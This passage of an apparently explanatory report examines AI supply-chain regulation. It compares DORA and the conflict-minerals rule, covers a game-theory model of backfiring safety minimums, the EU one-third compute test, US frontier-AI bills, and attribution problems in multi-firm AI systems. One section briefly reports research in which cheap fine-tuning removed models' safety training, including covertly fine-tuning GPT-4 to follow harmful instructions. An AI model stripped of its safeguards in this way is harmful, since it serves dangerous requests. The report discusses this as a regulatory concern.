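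DORA's registers are much better suited to tracing the effects of an outage than those of a shared model error. If A's service goes down, every bank that depends on it loses the service, and a list of A's customers is enough to see how far the disruption will spread. But if A's model misjudges a certain kind of borrower, banks that use it may all make the same bad loans while the service runs normally. To find those banks, a supervisor must know which model and version each one uses and for what purpose.

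### Tracing metal back to the mine

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 American financial reform law, deals with a longer supply chain. Armed groups in eastern Congo were earning money from mines, and Congress hoped disclosure would reduce this income. Under a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, companies with publicly traded shares must report each year on any of four minerals that their products need. A company must first make a "reasonable" inquiry into the minerals' country of origin. If it has reason to think they came from Congo or an adjoining country, and not from scrap, it must investigate their source and who handled them along the way.

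Congress told its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to assess the results. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) analyses a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 reports that companies filed in 2023. An estimated 63% of companies reached a preliminary view of where their minerals came from, up from 49% in 2015. But of those that went on to investigate, 62% could not determine whether the minerals came from the region. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* report on the 2022 filings put that figure at 53%. The difference doesn't establish that tracing got worse, because the margins of error are up to ten percentage points, but there is no sign of improvement after nearly a decade of filing.

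Only 15% of the companies that investigated could say whether their minerals had financed armed groups, and all of that 15% said the minerals had not. *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* points out that a company that found its minerals had financed armed groups would have to report this but would face no penalty for it. The company might still lose customers, so those with the worst suppliers have the least reason to investigate thoroughly.

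GAO describes several reasons why tracing fails, and people who trace datasets face similar problems. A company may have about 1,000 suppliers across many tiers, and it usually sends them a questionnaire. Of the companies that surveyed their suppliers in 2023, 42% did not get answers from all of them. Some suppliers list the sources for everything they sell, so the customer cannot tell which apply to the part it bought. Electronic components may also go back and forth between the same factories several times before they move on.

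Relatively few smelters and refiners process the world's supply, so inspecting them is easier than questioning every manufacturer, and 79% of companies used data from programmes that audit them. But smelters regard the identity of their mines as a trade secret, so some auditors publish only a combined list of countries for all the smelters in their programme. A customer cannot tell from this list where its own metal came from. Other smelters have left the audits, arguing that the American rule does not cover many of their buyers.

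Under some schemes, minerals travel from the mine to the smelter in tagged bags. Smugglers have obtained tags for minerals from unapproved mines, some of them controlled by armed groups, so these bags have complete paperwork that is false.

Enforcement has been weak. In 2014 an appeals court held that requiring companies to say their products had not been found "DRC conflict free" violated their First Amendment right to free speech. In 2017 SEC staff announced that they would not recommend action against companies that skipped the investigation. Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1 2026* confirms that this was still the policy in 2026, although companies must make the basic filing. The number of filers fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022. Mergers explain some of the fall, but people in the industry told GAO that some companies did not expect to be punished for not filing.

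### The cost and the effects in Congo

Before the rule took effect, the SEC predicted that companies would spend $3–4 billion on compliance at first and $207–609 million a year afterwards. In a June 2026 letter, the leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026), who want President Trump to end or relax the rule, cite a much lower estimate of actual spending. Their figures, $709 million and six million staff hours, come from a 2015 newspaper report. If those totals cover only the companies that filed in 2014, each company spent an average of about $540,000 and 4,500 hours, which is more than two years of one employee's time. The answer the companies reached was usually "undetermined".

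The rule also failed in its main aim of reducing violence. GAO compared the parts of eastern Congo that the law was most likely to affect with other parts, from 2004 to 2022, and found no evidence that violence had fallen because of it. In affected territories with small-scale gold mines, the monthly chance of a violent event rose by 43–95% from its average before the law. GAO did not find a similar rise around mines for the other three minerals.

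Gold is easy to carry and melt, and most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, which the rule does not cover. The usual explanation is that armed groups moved from the minerals buyers had begun to trace to gold, which buyers could not trace. A 2024 study by Baik and colleagues, which GAO summarises, fits this explanation. It found that after companies began filing, conflict became less likely in territories with an average number of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines and more likely in those with an average number of gold mines.

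Miners lost work as well. Jeffrey Bloem found in 2023 that tin, tantalum and tungsten mines had 42–51% fewer workers, and he suggests that some of those who lost their income joined armed groups. Parker and Vadheim found in 2017 that armed groups looted civilians more often after the law passed, perhaps to replace lost revenue. Avoiding the whole region cost buyers less than checking each mine. A Rwandan minister told Congress in 2015 that the result was an "Africa-free" market instead of a conflict-free one.

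It is hard to say how much of this the disclosure rule caused. Congo's president banned mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, just after Congress passed the law. GAO's definition of the affected territories includes the places under the ban, so the statistics cannot cleanly separate the effects of the ban from those of the rule. Wars and interference by neighbouring states also affected those provinces, and the SEC disputed some of GAO's findings and methods. There is strong evidence that the rule did not bring peace, and weaker evidence, though from several studies, that it made matters worse around gold mines.

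The rule produced some useful records. In 2014 the Commerce Department gave Congress a list of all known processing facilities worldwide, so officials and buyers knew which chokepoints to examine. Some companies dropped smelters that failed audits. But the department could not tell which facilities handled minerals that financed armed groups, and the SEC could require reports but not stop shipments. DORA's supervisors, by contrast, gained both a list of chokepoints and the power to act on it.

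Congress may now repeal the disclosure requirements. A repeal bill, U.S. Congress' *H.R. 7085* (2026), went to the full House in March 2026. The committee had approved it by 30 votes to 24, according to FastDemocracy's *HR 7085* (2026), a page that tracks the bill.

### Lessons for AI

Common identifiers matter more than extra fields, and they are much easier to agree on before the first filing than after. DORA identifies companies, but an AI register would also have to identify models and their versions. AI bills of materials could include both kinds of identifier.

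DORA also offers a sensible way to decide how deep a map should go. Firms must trace the chain wherever a failure would disrupt an important service. A fixed number of tiers would include trivial suppliers and still miss an important one just beyond the limit. An AI register could use the same approach for high-risk products, but it would need a broader test than disruption, because a biased dataset can do harm without interrupting a service.

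The minerals rule shows that the developers of widely used models should supply the information. If 1,000 firms build products on A's model, a rule like section 1502 would require each of them to ask A about its training data, directly or through another supplier. With a central register, A would file once. Developers like A are in roughly the same position as smelters, and they also want to keep their sources secret. The register should require a separate list of datasets for each model, or developers will hand over one list for everything they make.

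Under the minerals rule, companies could give "could not determine" as their final answer every year, and they kept doing so. Firms should face consequences for blank answers, but fining them for every blank would encourage them to invent answers. A better form would distinguish "none", "asked and refused" and "never asked", much as *Ecosystem Graphs* separated unknown facts from things that did not exist. The regulator could then penalise the supplier who refused or the customer who never asked.

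The shift to gold suggests that rules with partial coverage can push activity toward whatever they leave out. If developers have to name the datasets they buy but not the models whose outputs they train on, some will probably train on more model outputs. The retreat from Central Africa may also have a parallel, since a hospital that has to document every component could stop using models from small or volunteer developers, including good ones. Short forms and free help with filling them in would reduce that risk.

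Copying makes AI models harder to trace than metal in one respect. A smelter cannot sell more tin than it takes in, so an auditor can compare the weights and ask about any difference. A downloadable model can be copied any number of times without the developer losing its own copy, so auditors have no similar check. A digital fingerprint can identify an exact copy more reliably than any test can trace melted gold, but it cannot identify a fine-tuned copy. Regulators can therefore hope for a fairly complete list of the companies that sell access to a model, but not of everyone who has a copy.

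AI products also change after sale. The tin in a telephone stays the same, so it needs to be investigated only once. A's model may change every few weeks while the bank's contract with B stays the same, and an annual register would not show those changes. An AI register would need an update whenever a supplier replaced a model or changed it materially. The advantage is that A can correct a fault in its online service for every customer at once, whereas a manufacturer cannot remove the tin from telephones it has already sold.

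## Who must make the system safe: the model's developer, the firm that adapts it, or both?

A supplier register can show that firm B's transcription product depends on developer A's model, but one of the two still has to make the product safe. Developer A could train its model to mark unclear speech instead of guessing. Firm B could test the product on recorded consultations and block any note in which a dose looks wrong. Both measures cost money, so each firm would rather leave the work to the other. A law that requires only one firm to act may therefore change how much the other does.

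### A safety rule that makes the product less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this problem as a game. (Laufer and Kleinberg also worked on the study of model family trees on Hugging Face.) A regulator first announces minimum levels of safety. The developer, A, then decides how much safety to build into its model, and the modifier, B, decides how much to add. Safer products earn more, and the two firms share the revenue. If A adds an amount *a* and B adds an amount *b*, their profits are

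A's profit = δr(a + b) − c_A a²

B's profit = (1 − δ)r(a + b) − c_B b²

where r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is A's share of it, and c_A and c_B set the firms' costs. Because the amounts are squared, each further improvement costs more than the last. A firm that expects to lose money pulls out, and then neither firm earns anything.

Suppose r, c_A and c_B all equal 1 and the firms have agreed to split revenue equally. One more unit of safety earns B half a unit of revenue and costs it 2b. B stops when 2b = 0.5, so it adds 0.25 whatever A has done. The same calculation gives 0.25 for A. Final safety is 0.50, and each firm makes 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

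Now the regulator requires B alone to sell a product with safety of at least 0.45, which is below the 0.50 the product already reaches. A knows that B must reach 0.45 even if A does nothing. In that case B spends 0.45² = 0.2025 and receives 0.225, so it keeps a small profit and stays in business. A also receives 0.225 but spends nothing, so it makes more than the 0.1875 it made before. A therefore stops investing, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.45.

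| Minimum safety required | A adds | B adds | Final safety | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.45 from B | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.023 |
| 0.55 from B | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.274 | 0 |
| 0.30 from A | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.213 |
| 0.25 from A, 0.55 from B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.213 | 0.185 |
| 0.30 from A, 0.60 from B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

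A stricter minimum of 0.55 on B alone raises safety, but B pays for nearly all of it. A adds just enough to stop B from pulling out, and B makes no profit. If the regulator also requires 0.25 from A, safety is again 0.55 and the firms share the cost more evenly. B still earns slightly less than it did with no rule.

With minimums of 0.30 for A and 0.60 for B, both firms earn more than they would without regulation. Without minimums, each firm ignores the half of the revenue that goes to the other when it decides how much to spend, so both spend too little even for their own good. They could promise each other to spend more, but B moves last and would profit from breaking its promise. A legal minimum makes the promise believable. Laufer and colleagues think this may help explain why some companies call for regulation of their own industry.

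A minimum safety standard for developer A alone does not backfire in this example, because B still adds 0.25 to the safety level it receives. In a more complex version of the game, which has three firms adapting the model and includes performance as well as safety, regulating only the developer improved safety slightly in all three firms' fields, but regulating both the developer and the adapting firms did better.

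### How far to trust the game

Laufer and colleagues prove more generally that, for any split that gives both firms something, some minimum imposed on the modifier alone will lower safety. In the worked example, every minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 does so. Below 0.375, A earns more by carrying on as before, so the rule changes nothing. The danger therefore lies in rules that require slightly less than firms already deliver. This is uncomfortable for regulators, who often start with a requirement close to current practice because industry will accept it.

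But the proof is about a theoretical game, and Laufer and colleagues have no data on how firms responded to an actual rule. They assume that buyers pay more for safer products, that A can predict exactly what B will do and that nobody breaks the rules. They also treat safety as a single quantity, so B can make up for anything A leaves out by spending enough.

That last assumption seems the most doubtful. B can filter bad output, but it may be unable to remove a flaw from a model it cannot inspect. If B could not fix the flaw however much it spent, a minimum safety standard for B would press A to fix it, because B would otherwise have to pull out and A would lose the business. The standard is more likely to backfire for work that either firm could do, such as testing for common errors.

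The game also leaves out competition. If B could switch to a rival developer whose model needed less work, A would have less freedom to cut its spending. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) model one developer that serves two competing modifiers. They study how much consumers gain rather than how safe the product is. In their game, policies that promote price competition help consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive. Because the results depend so much on costs, they are more useful for spotting a risk in a planned rule than for predicting its effect.

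Part of European law resembles the case in which only B must meet a minimum. If A's model poses no systemic risk, the AI Act requires A to document it but not to reduce its risks. If B's product is high-risk, B will have to manage risks and test the whole product. A might respond by doing less, depending partly on how the requirements compare with what the market already delivers, which is hard to know before they apply. For models with systemic risk, the Act is closer to the two-sided rule because their developers must also evaluate the models and reduce the risks they find.

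### Europe's one-third test

To put duties on both firms, lawmakers have to decide when a modifier has changed a model enough to count as the provider of a new one. The AI Act gives no figure, but under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a modifier becomes a provider if its training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. The guidelines call this threshold indicative, so it does not bind the courts.

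Suppose A trained its model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the one-third threshold is 10²⁴. If B adapts the model with 8 × 10²³ operations, it stays below the threshold. If B uses 1.2 × 10²⁴, it becomes a provider and must prepare documentation, though mainly about its own changes.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less computation than the threshold. Training computation is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 50 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data needs 6 × 5 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the same number as A's. If B trains it further on a billion tokens of hospital records, that takes 3 × 10²⁰ operations, one ten-thousandth of the original amount. B would need more than three trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

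If B does not know how much computation A used and cannot estimate it, the guidelines provide two fallback thresholds. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, if the original model has systemic risk. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². The lower threshold would normally apply to A's model, because the Act presumes systemic risk only above 10²⁵ operations.

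The fallback for A's model is thus about one-thirtieth of the threshold B would face if it knew the model's true training computation. A modifier that used 10²³ operations would be a provider only if A did not publish that figure. The Act requires the figure in the documentation for regulators but not in the minimum documentation for firms like B. Adding it there would take A little effort and would let B work out which rules apply to it.

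Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, report that the AI Office expected very few modifiers to come under the rules. That was probably right for the fine-tuning of the time, but more heavily modified models have since reached the market. Cursor says its own training of the coding model Composer 2 used about three times as much computation as training the Kimi base model, which is about nine times the threshold. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model and Cursor offers it in Europe, Cursor is the provider of a new model.

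The guidelines have not settled when a fine-tuner becomes a provider. In June 2026, Teichmann called this a grey area in urgent need of further guidance, and suggested looking at how far the model's behaviour has changed or at whether the modifier has given it a high-risk use.

### Small changes that add up

Suppose B trains A's model further every six months, using 4 × 10²³ operations each time. Each round is about 13% of the original 3 × 10²⁴, so the total reaches 27% after a year and 40% after eighteen months. B becomes a provider in the third round if it adds the rounds together, but never does if it measures each one separately. A test that compares "the modification" with "the original model" does not by itself show which method is right, or whether the original is A's first release or the version B had before its latest round.

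A chain of firms makes the problem harder. Suppose five firms modify the model one after another, and each uses 30% of the computation that has gone into the version it receives. No firm exceeds a third of that amount. Yet the final model has taken

3 × 10²⁴ × 1.3⁵ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is above the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If each step counts separately, nobody has become the provider of a new model along the way, and A's documentation describes a model with little more than a quarter of the computation. If every step counts towards one total, the last firm may have to answer for four other firms' training, about which it may know very little.

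Long chains of heavy modification are probably rare, since most of the fine-tuning recorded on Hugging Face stops after one step. Repeated updates by one firm are much more common. A sensible rule would compare the total computation a firm has used across all its changes with the computation used to produce the version it first received. Each firm could apply this rule from its own records. For longer chains, each firm could pass on a running total and the name of the parent model, which would add only one line to the documentation.

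### When a new use is enough

Computation is irrelevant under Article 25(1) of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems. A firm becomes the provider of such a system if it puts its own name or trademark on one already on the market, makes a substantial modification to one that remains high-risk afterwards, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, as in the earlier example of the dosing adviser.

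The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. Suppose B's product counts as high-risk, and a hospital group retrains it to recommend treatment as well as write notes. The group becomes the provider, however brief the retraining. If B had planned and assessed that change beforehand, the same retraining might not be a substantial modification, so the rule gives suppliers a reason to anticipate the changes their customers will want.

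A clinic chain that sells B's product under its own brand also becomes the provider, although a contract can leave the work of compliance with B. Patients and doctors will look to the name on the product, and the rule gives the chain a reason to check what it is selling, though it may seem harsh on a firm that made no technical changes.

Article 25 transfers the main duty rather than sharing it. Once another firm becomes the provider of a system, the original provider is no longer treated as that system's provider, though it must normally still supply information and technical help. This is fair if the new provider caused the new risk, but less satisfactory if the risk comes from a weakness in the original system that only the original provider could have corrected.

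### Cheap changes with large effects

The one-third test measures effort, but in AI a small effort can make a large difference. Williams and colleagues describe research in which fine-tuning removed a model's safety training at low cost and left most of its abilities intact. In one experiment, researchers used OpenAI's own online service to covertly fine-tune GPT-4 until it acted on harmful instructions. In another, fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets accidentally weakened models' safeguards. B could likewise weaken the model's safeguards without noticing when it fine-tunes on its hospital records.

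Modifiers can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues summarise a study by Davidson and colleagues, which found that most techniques for improving models after their main training raised scores on the chosen benchmarks by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. A fivefold increase would take A's model to 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the systemic risk threshold. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training computation. The gains were on particular benchmarks, so the whole model may not have become that much more powerful, but a modifier could still add a worrying skill with a thirtieth of the computation needed to meet the test.

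Some ways of customising a model involve no training. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* arranges customisation methods on a scale, from writing better prompts, through connecting the model to a company's documents, to fine-tuning and finally training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. In one example, a system helps workers maintain machinery by looking up instructions. If the documents are out of date, the system could endanger the workers, even though nobody has changed the model.

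Hacker and Holweg propose a hybrid test that combines a computation threshold with "consequence scanning", a review of whether a change to the model creates a new risk or worsens an existing one. They draw on failure mode and effects analysis, a long-established engineering method. Engineers list the ways a product could fail, then rate each by its severity, its likelihood and the difficulty of detecting it. In a common version, they score each factor from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores.

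Suppose that after fine-tuning, B's product occasionally drops the word "no" from "no known allergies". B might score this error 9 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 8 for difficulty of detection, because the sentence still reads naturally. Multiplied together, the scores give 144. A misspelt clinic name might score 1, 6 and 1, for a total of 6. The scores are rough, but they help B focus on the rarer, more dangerous error, which a count of operations would not reveal.

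The review must be able to trigger duties even when the modifier has used very little computation, because such changes can still be dangerous. Its main weakness is that it relies on judgement. A firm can easily calculate a third of a known number, but two careful engineers may disagree about whether a risk is new. B would also be judging its own work and would have a reason to find that nothing had changed. Williams and colleagues recognise a similar trade-off, in which general criteria fit the purpose of a rule better and need fewer updates but leave firms less certain whether the rule covers them.

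A rule could limit the uncertainty by keeping the computation threshold as an automatic trigger and requiring a short written review below it only in listed situations. The list could include changes that may affect a model's refusals of dangerous requests, and products for medicine or other sensitive fields. Most firms that teach a model their house style would then have nothing to file. B would have to write a few pages, which seems reasonable for a company whose software writes medical records.

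Hacker and Holweg also propose dividing the testing. The developer would test the unmodified model on standard benchmarks and publish the results, and the modifier would test its own version in the setting where people will use it. This division suits what each firm can do, because A cannot recreate a noisy consulting room for every language its customers serve, and B cannot afford to check A's model for everything it might do.

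### American bills aim at the top of the chain

California came close to making developers answer for other firms' modifications. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have covered models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations and costing over $100 million to train. A firm that fine-tuned such a model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have taken on a developer's duties. Below those limits, the modified version would have counted as a "derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that it did not cause catastrophic harm.

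California's threshold was a fixed number of operations. For a model of 10²⁶ operations, it equaled 30% of the original computation, close to the Commission's one third, but for a model ten times larger it would have been only 3%. The two rules differed more on modifications below the threshold. The Commission's test makes nobody a new provider in that case, whereas SB 1047 would have kept the original developer responsible for the modified model. The bill would therefore have burdened developers of open models most, because they cannot watch for dangerous fine-tuning and stop it once they have published a model for download, while companies that sell online access can.

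California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. The state's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025 and requires less of developers. Its definition of catastrophic risk, which Counsel Stack reproduces, excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm".

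Federal bills have followed California's later approach. In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and developers with more than $50 million in annual revenue. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that recent state laws have no such revenue threshold for frontier developers.

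Two of the draft's terms are easy to misread. A "material modification" is a change to the developer's safety framework, the document that explains how it manages catastrophic risk, and does not refer to fine-tuning. A "substantial modification" is a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed that calls for a new risk assessment. The draft's examples are releasing the model's weights, adding a feature and enabling a new way to fine-tune the model. So A makes a substantial modification if it opens its model to fine-tuning by customers, but the definition does not clearly apply to B when B then fine-tunes the model.

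This approach has some merit because it makes A consider what its customers might do before giving them the means to do it. But it works only if A can foresee the dangerous changes, and A will probably know little about medical transcription.

In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with duties in three tiers:

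| Tier | Size over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register, and pay for a yearly independent audit |
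| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also give a licensed outside organisation continuing access to assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

A cosponsor, Scott Franklin, said that the bill focuses on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But the July text leaves some doubt about whether it also covers firms that modify another company's model. It counts the computation for the original training run together with any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose company A trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and company B fine-tunes it with 10²¹. If A's computation counts towards the total for B's version, B has made a frontier model and might have to publish a report.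 If only B's own computation counts, B's total is one hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

The second reading is more plausible because the bill defines a frontier developer as a firm that trained a frontier model "using" the required amount of computing power, and B did not use that amount. But the lowest tier has no minimum size, so the other reading could cover thousands of small firms. Adding one sentence to the definition would remove the doubt.

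The July bill also gives the Commerce Department power to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a final order would last up to 90 days, and the department could renew it only after a new finding. An order against A's model could shut down every product built on it, including B's. Before acting, officials would want to know who depends on the model, so that hospitals, for example, had time to switch to another system.

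Both the June draft and the July bill leave most regulation of the downstream supply chain to the states. For three years, the June draft would override state laws that specifically target model development, but not laws on how people use or deploy AI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. A state rule for fine-tuners could count as either kind of law, because fine-tuning is a form of development that usually serves one particular use. The July bill avoids much of this difficulty because it would block only new state duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk, such as audits and incident reports.

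Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, reports that the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards and would not override stronger state laws. The article also covers Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That is a much stronger control than a published report, but it too applies at the top of the chain, so approval of A's model would not show that B's product was safe for patients. Neither bill had become law by early December, nor had a third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, which also deals with liability.

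| Rule or proposal | Change that triggers a duty | Who takes on the duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's one-third test | Further training with more than a third of the original computation | The modifier, mainly for its own changes | In use as guidance |
| Article 25(1) of the AI Act | New brand, substantial modification or new high-risk use | The firm responsible for the change | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
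| California's SB 1047 | Fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, costing over $10 million | The modifier; below that, the original developer | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Great American AI Act | Significant change in how a frontier model is deployed | The frontier developer | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | The same | The frontier developer; unclear for small modifiers | Since revised; not law |
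| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | The company that releases it | Not law |

### The case for starting with the developer

Regulators have good practical reasons to start with developers, who are few and mostly rich. A fix to a model they sell online also reaches every product built on it. Modifiers are much harder to supervise. Williams and colleagues note that Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of the year. Modifiers range from individuals to multinationals, so a single set of duties would suit few of them.

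Developers can also limit what modifiers do. A company that offers fine-tuning online can screen the training data, test the resulting model and close the accounts of customers who remove its safeguards. Williams and colleagues expect that rules requiring developers to deal with the risks of modification will be necessary. Even with such rules, they say, regulating modifiers directly may be justified when a firm has made a change that raises risk to an unacceptable level, or is likely to, and when duties on that firm would meaningfully reduce the risk.

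The milder alternative for modifiers is to publish voluntary guidance and clarify how ordinary negligence law applies to them. The evidence so far gives this approach some support, because Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modification had caused concrete harm. They mention modified image generators that make more realistic deepfakes, but could not confirm that particular abusive images came from modified models. However, the small number of cases is weak evidence of safety, because journalists and victims rarely know whether the model had been modified.

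Guidance and negligence law seem adequate for most modifiers, such as a shop that trains a chatbot on its returns policy. They are less adequate for B, because a patient can sue only after an injury and must usually prove what caused it, which is difficult when several firms contributed. Hacker and Holweg propose using the same test to decide when a modifier becomes a new provider and when it becomes a manufacturer under product liability law, which would make liability somewhat more predictable.

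Teichmann's principles for dividing duties help show the limits of the argument for placing those duties on developers. Under two of the principles, a duty should fall on the firm that controls the source of a risk and on the firm that can foresee the harm. A controls how its model was trained and can foresee general dangers, such as help with weapons, while B controls the hospital records and knows that doctors will rely on the notes. Hacker and Holweg similarly conclude that a developer should generally not answer for risks that arise only from how someone else applies its model, unless it failed to give adequate instructions or warnings.

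The best division of responsibility therefore depends on the kind of harm. For catastrophic misuse, the developer should have the main duty, including a duty to control fine-tuning where it can. For errors in a particular field, the modifier needs duties of its own, because nobody else can test the product properly. Based on the game, regulators who set a minimum standard for the modifier should set it no lower than what careful firms already achieve. They should also require the developer to keep up the work that only it can do well.

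This division is hardest to apply to open models. Once A has published its model, it cannot screen anyone's training data or close an account, and B may be one of thousands of firms that A has never heard of. A's last real chance to prevent dangerous modifications is before release, when it could fine-tune the model as an attacker would, see how easily the safeguards can be removed, and then decide whether to publish the weights.

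## Can a map show which component caused a harm?

A complete map of the transcription product would show that firm B built it from developer A's model and the records of hospitals C and D. If the product then wrote a wrong dose, the map would show whom to question, but not whether the fault lay in A's model, B's fine-tuning, one hospital's records or the clinic's settings. The parts of an AI product are harder to isolate than a car's brake, which a mechanic can remove and test alone.

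### Lego and soup

Hopkins and colleagues contrast Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour when joined, with the ingredients of a blended soup. When developer B fine-tunes a model that developer A trained, B changes the same numbers that A's training produced, so no part of the finished model comes only from A or only from B.

Their formal definition treats each step as a function. B's fine-tuning, for example, takes A's model and the hospital records as inputs and returns B's model. A supply chain is non-modular if a different set of functions could have produced a final model that behaves the same way. Suppose the final result is A's contribution multiplied by B's, and it should be 2 × 3 = 6. If it is 12, nobody can tell from the result alone whether A contributed 4 instead of 2 or B contributed 6 instead of 3.

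An investigator who could examine A's contribution directly would know at once. Non-modularity therefore limits what people can infer from a finished product much more than what they can learn by examining the earlier versions.

Even if B finds the cause, it may not be able to remove it. Hopkins and colleagues use the term "dispersed control" for cases in which a firm cannot reverse the effects of an upstream change, whatever it does to its own component.

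### Explanations get worse as they travel

Hopkins and colleagues tested what happens when each firm explains only its own step. Their example is an employer that must explain a decision by a hiring tool built from several companies' services. Each company feeds its model many slightly altered copies of one input and fits a straight line to the results to estimate how much a small change in each input would change the output. The employer then multiplies the estimates along the chain. If an extra year of experience adds 2 points to one service's score, and each of those points adds 3 to the final score, the extra year adds 6 points to the final score.

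Errors also multiply along the chain. If each of five links overstates its effect by 10%, the combined explanation overstates the total effect by 61%, since 1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61. Real errors partly cancel out, but Hopkins and colleagues prove that the upper limit on the expected error grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

They also ran 50 simulated trials, each with 100 artificial inputs of 12 features. Small neural networks passed their outputs down trees of varying depth and width. The researchers compared the explanation assembled from the separate steps with one calculated from the whole system. The two diverged more as the trees grew deeper and as more networks fed into each one. A rejected applicant who followed the assembled explanation would also have had to change more to be accepted than one who followed the whole-system explanation.

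The networks were tiny and the data artificial, so a regulator cannot use the results to decide how long a chain may safely be. The method also works better on a score than on a page of medical notes. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that lawmakers who require explanations should limit the size of the chain or demand more accurate explanations from upstream firms as the chain grows. After a serious injury, it is better to let an investigator query the whole system. This can take hundreds or thousands of queries per explanation, which is too expensive to do for every job application but affordable in a court case.

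### A base model limits later choices

Their other case study examines how a developer's choices affect a modifier. The researchers trained image classifiers to tell water birds from land birds. Most water birds in the pictures had water behind them, so a classifier could rely on the background instead of the bird. The background stood in for a sensitive attribute such as race or sex.

Hopkins and colleagues trained base models with penalties for unfairness that ranged from zero to very strong, using three definitions of fairness and 20 random starting points. They then fine-tuned the models on different images with further fairness penalties, training more than 10,000 models in total. The stronger the penalty on the base model, the worse the trade-off between accuracy and fairness in the fine-tuned models. The definition of fairness used for the base model mattered more than the one used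 in fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning could undo the base model's fairness, though other goals would suffer. B's product may therefore be unfair even if A's model is certified as fair. A poor result from B also does not show that B was careless, because A's design may have left B no good option.

The experiment probably overstates how much a base model limits a firm that modifies it, because the researchers fine-tuned only the final layer of each network. A firm that retrains the whole model has more freedom. The researchers also stress that the results are not an argument against fairness, since any upstream choice, including ignoring fairness, can have such effects.

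### Every part passes, but the product fails

Hiring tools show how this complicates an audit. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reviews research and three sets of rules on such tools. In its main example, one company's software reads CVs, another's ranks the applicants, and the employer sets the score needed for an interview. The combination discriminates even though each part may seem unbiased on its own.

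The four-fifths rule, an American guideline, treats a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as a sign of discrimination. Suppose the first program correctly reads 95% of CVs from one group and 86% from another, and the ranking program then passes 50% and 44%, respectively, of those it receives.

| Stage | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 2's rate as a share of group 1's |
|---|---|---|---|
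| Reading CVs | 95% | 86% | 90.5% |
| Ranking | 50% | 44% | 88.0% |
| Both stages | 47.5% | 37.8% | 79.7% |

Each program passes the test on its own, but the complete tool fails it. The tool would have passed with equal treatment at either stage, so each vendor can truthfully say that the breach would not have happened without the other.

New York City's law on hiring tools requires employers to arrange yearly bias audits but places no duties on vendors, which can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research that found only 5% of employers had posted the required reports. They also point out that the firm legally required to correct the bias may have no power to change the software.

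Their study contains no new measurements, so it cannot show how often such combinations cause discrimination. They argue that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system even if all cooperated, but this is probably too pessimistic. An outside auditor with access to every part could replace one part at a time and measure the difference, which is close to their proposal to test components both separately and together.

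### Running both models on the failing input

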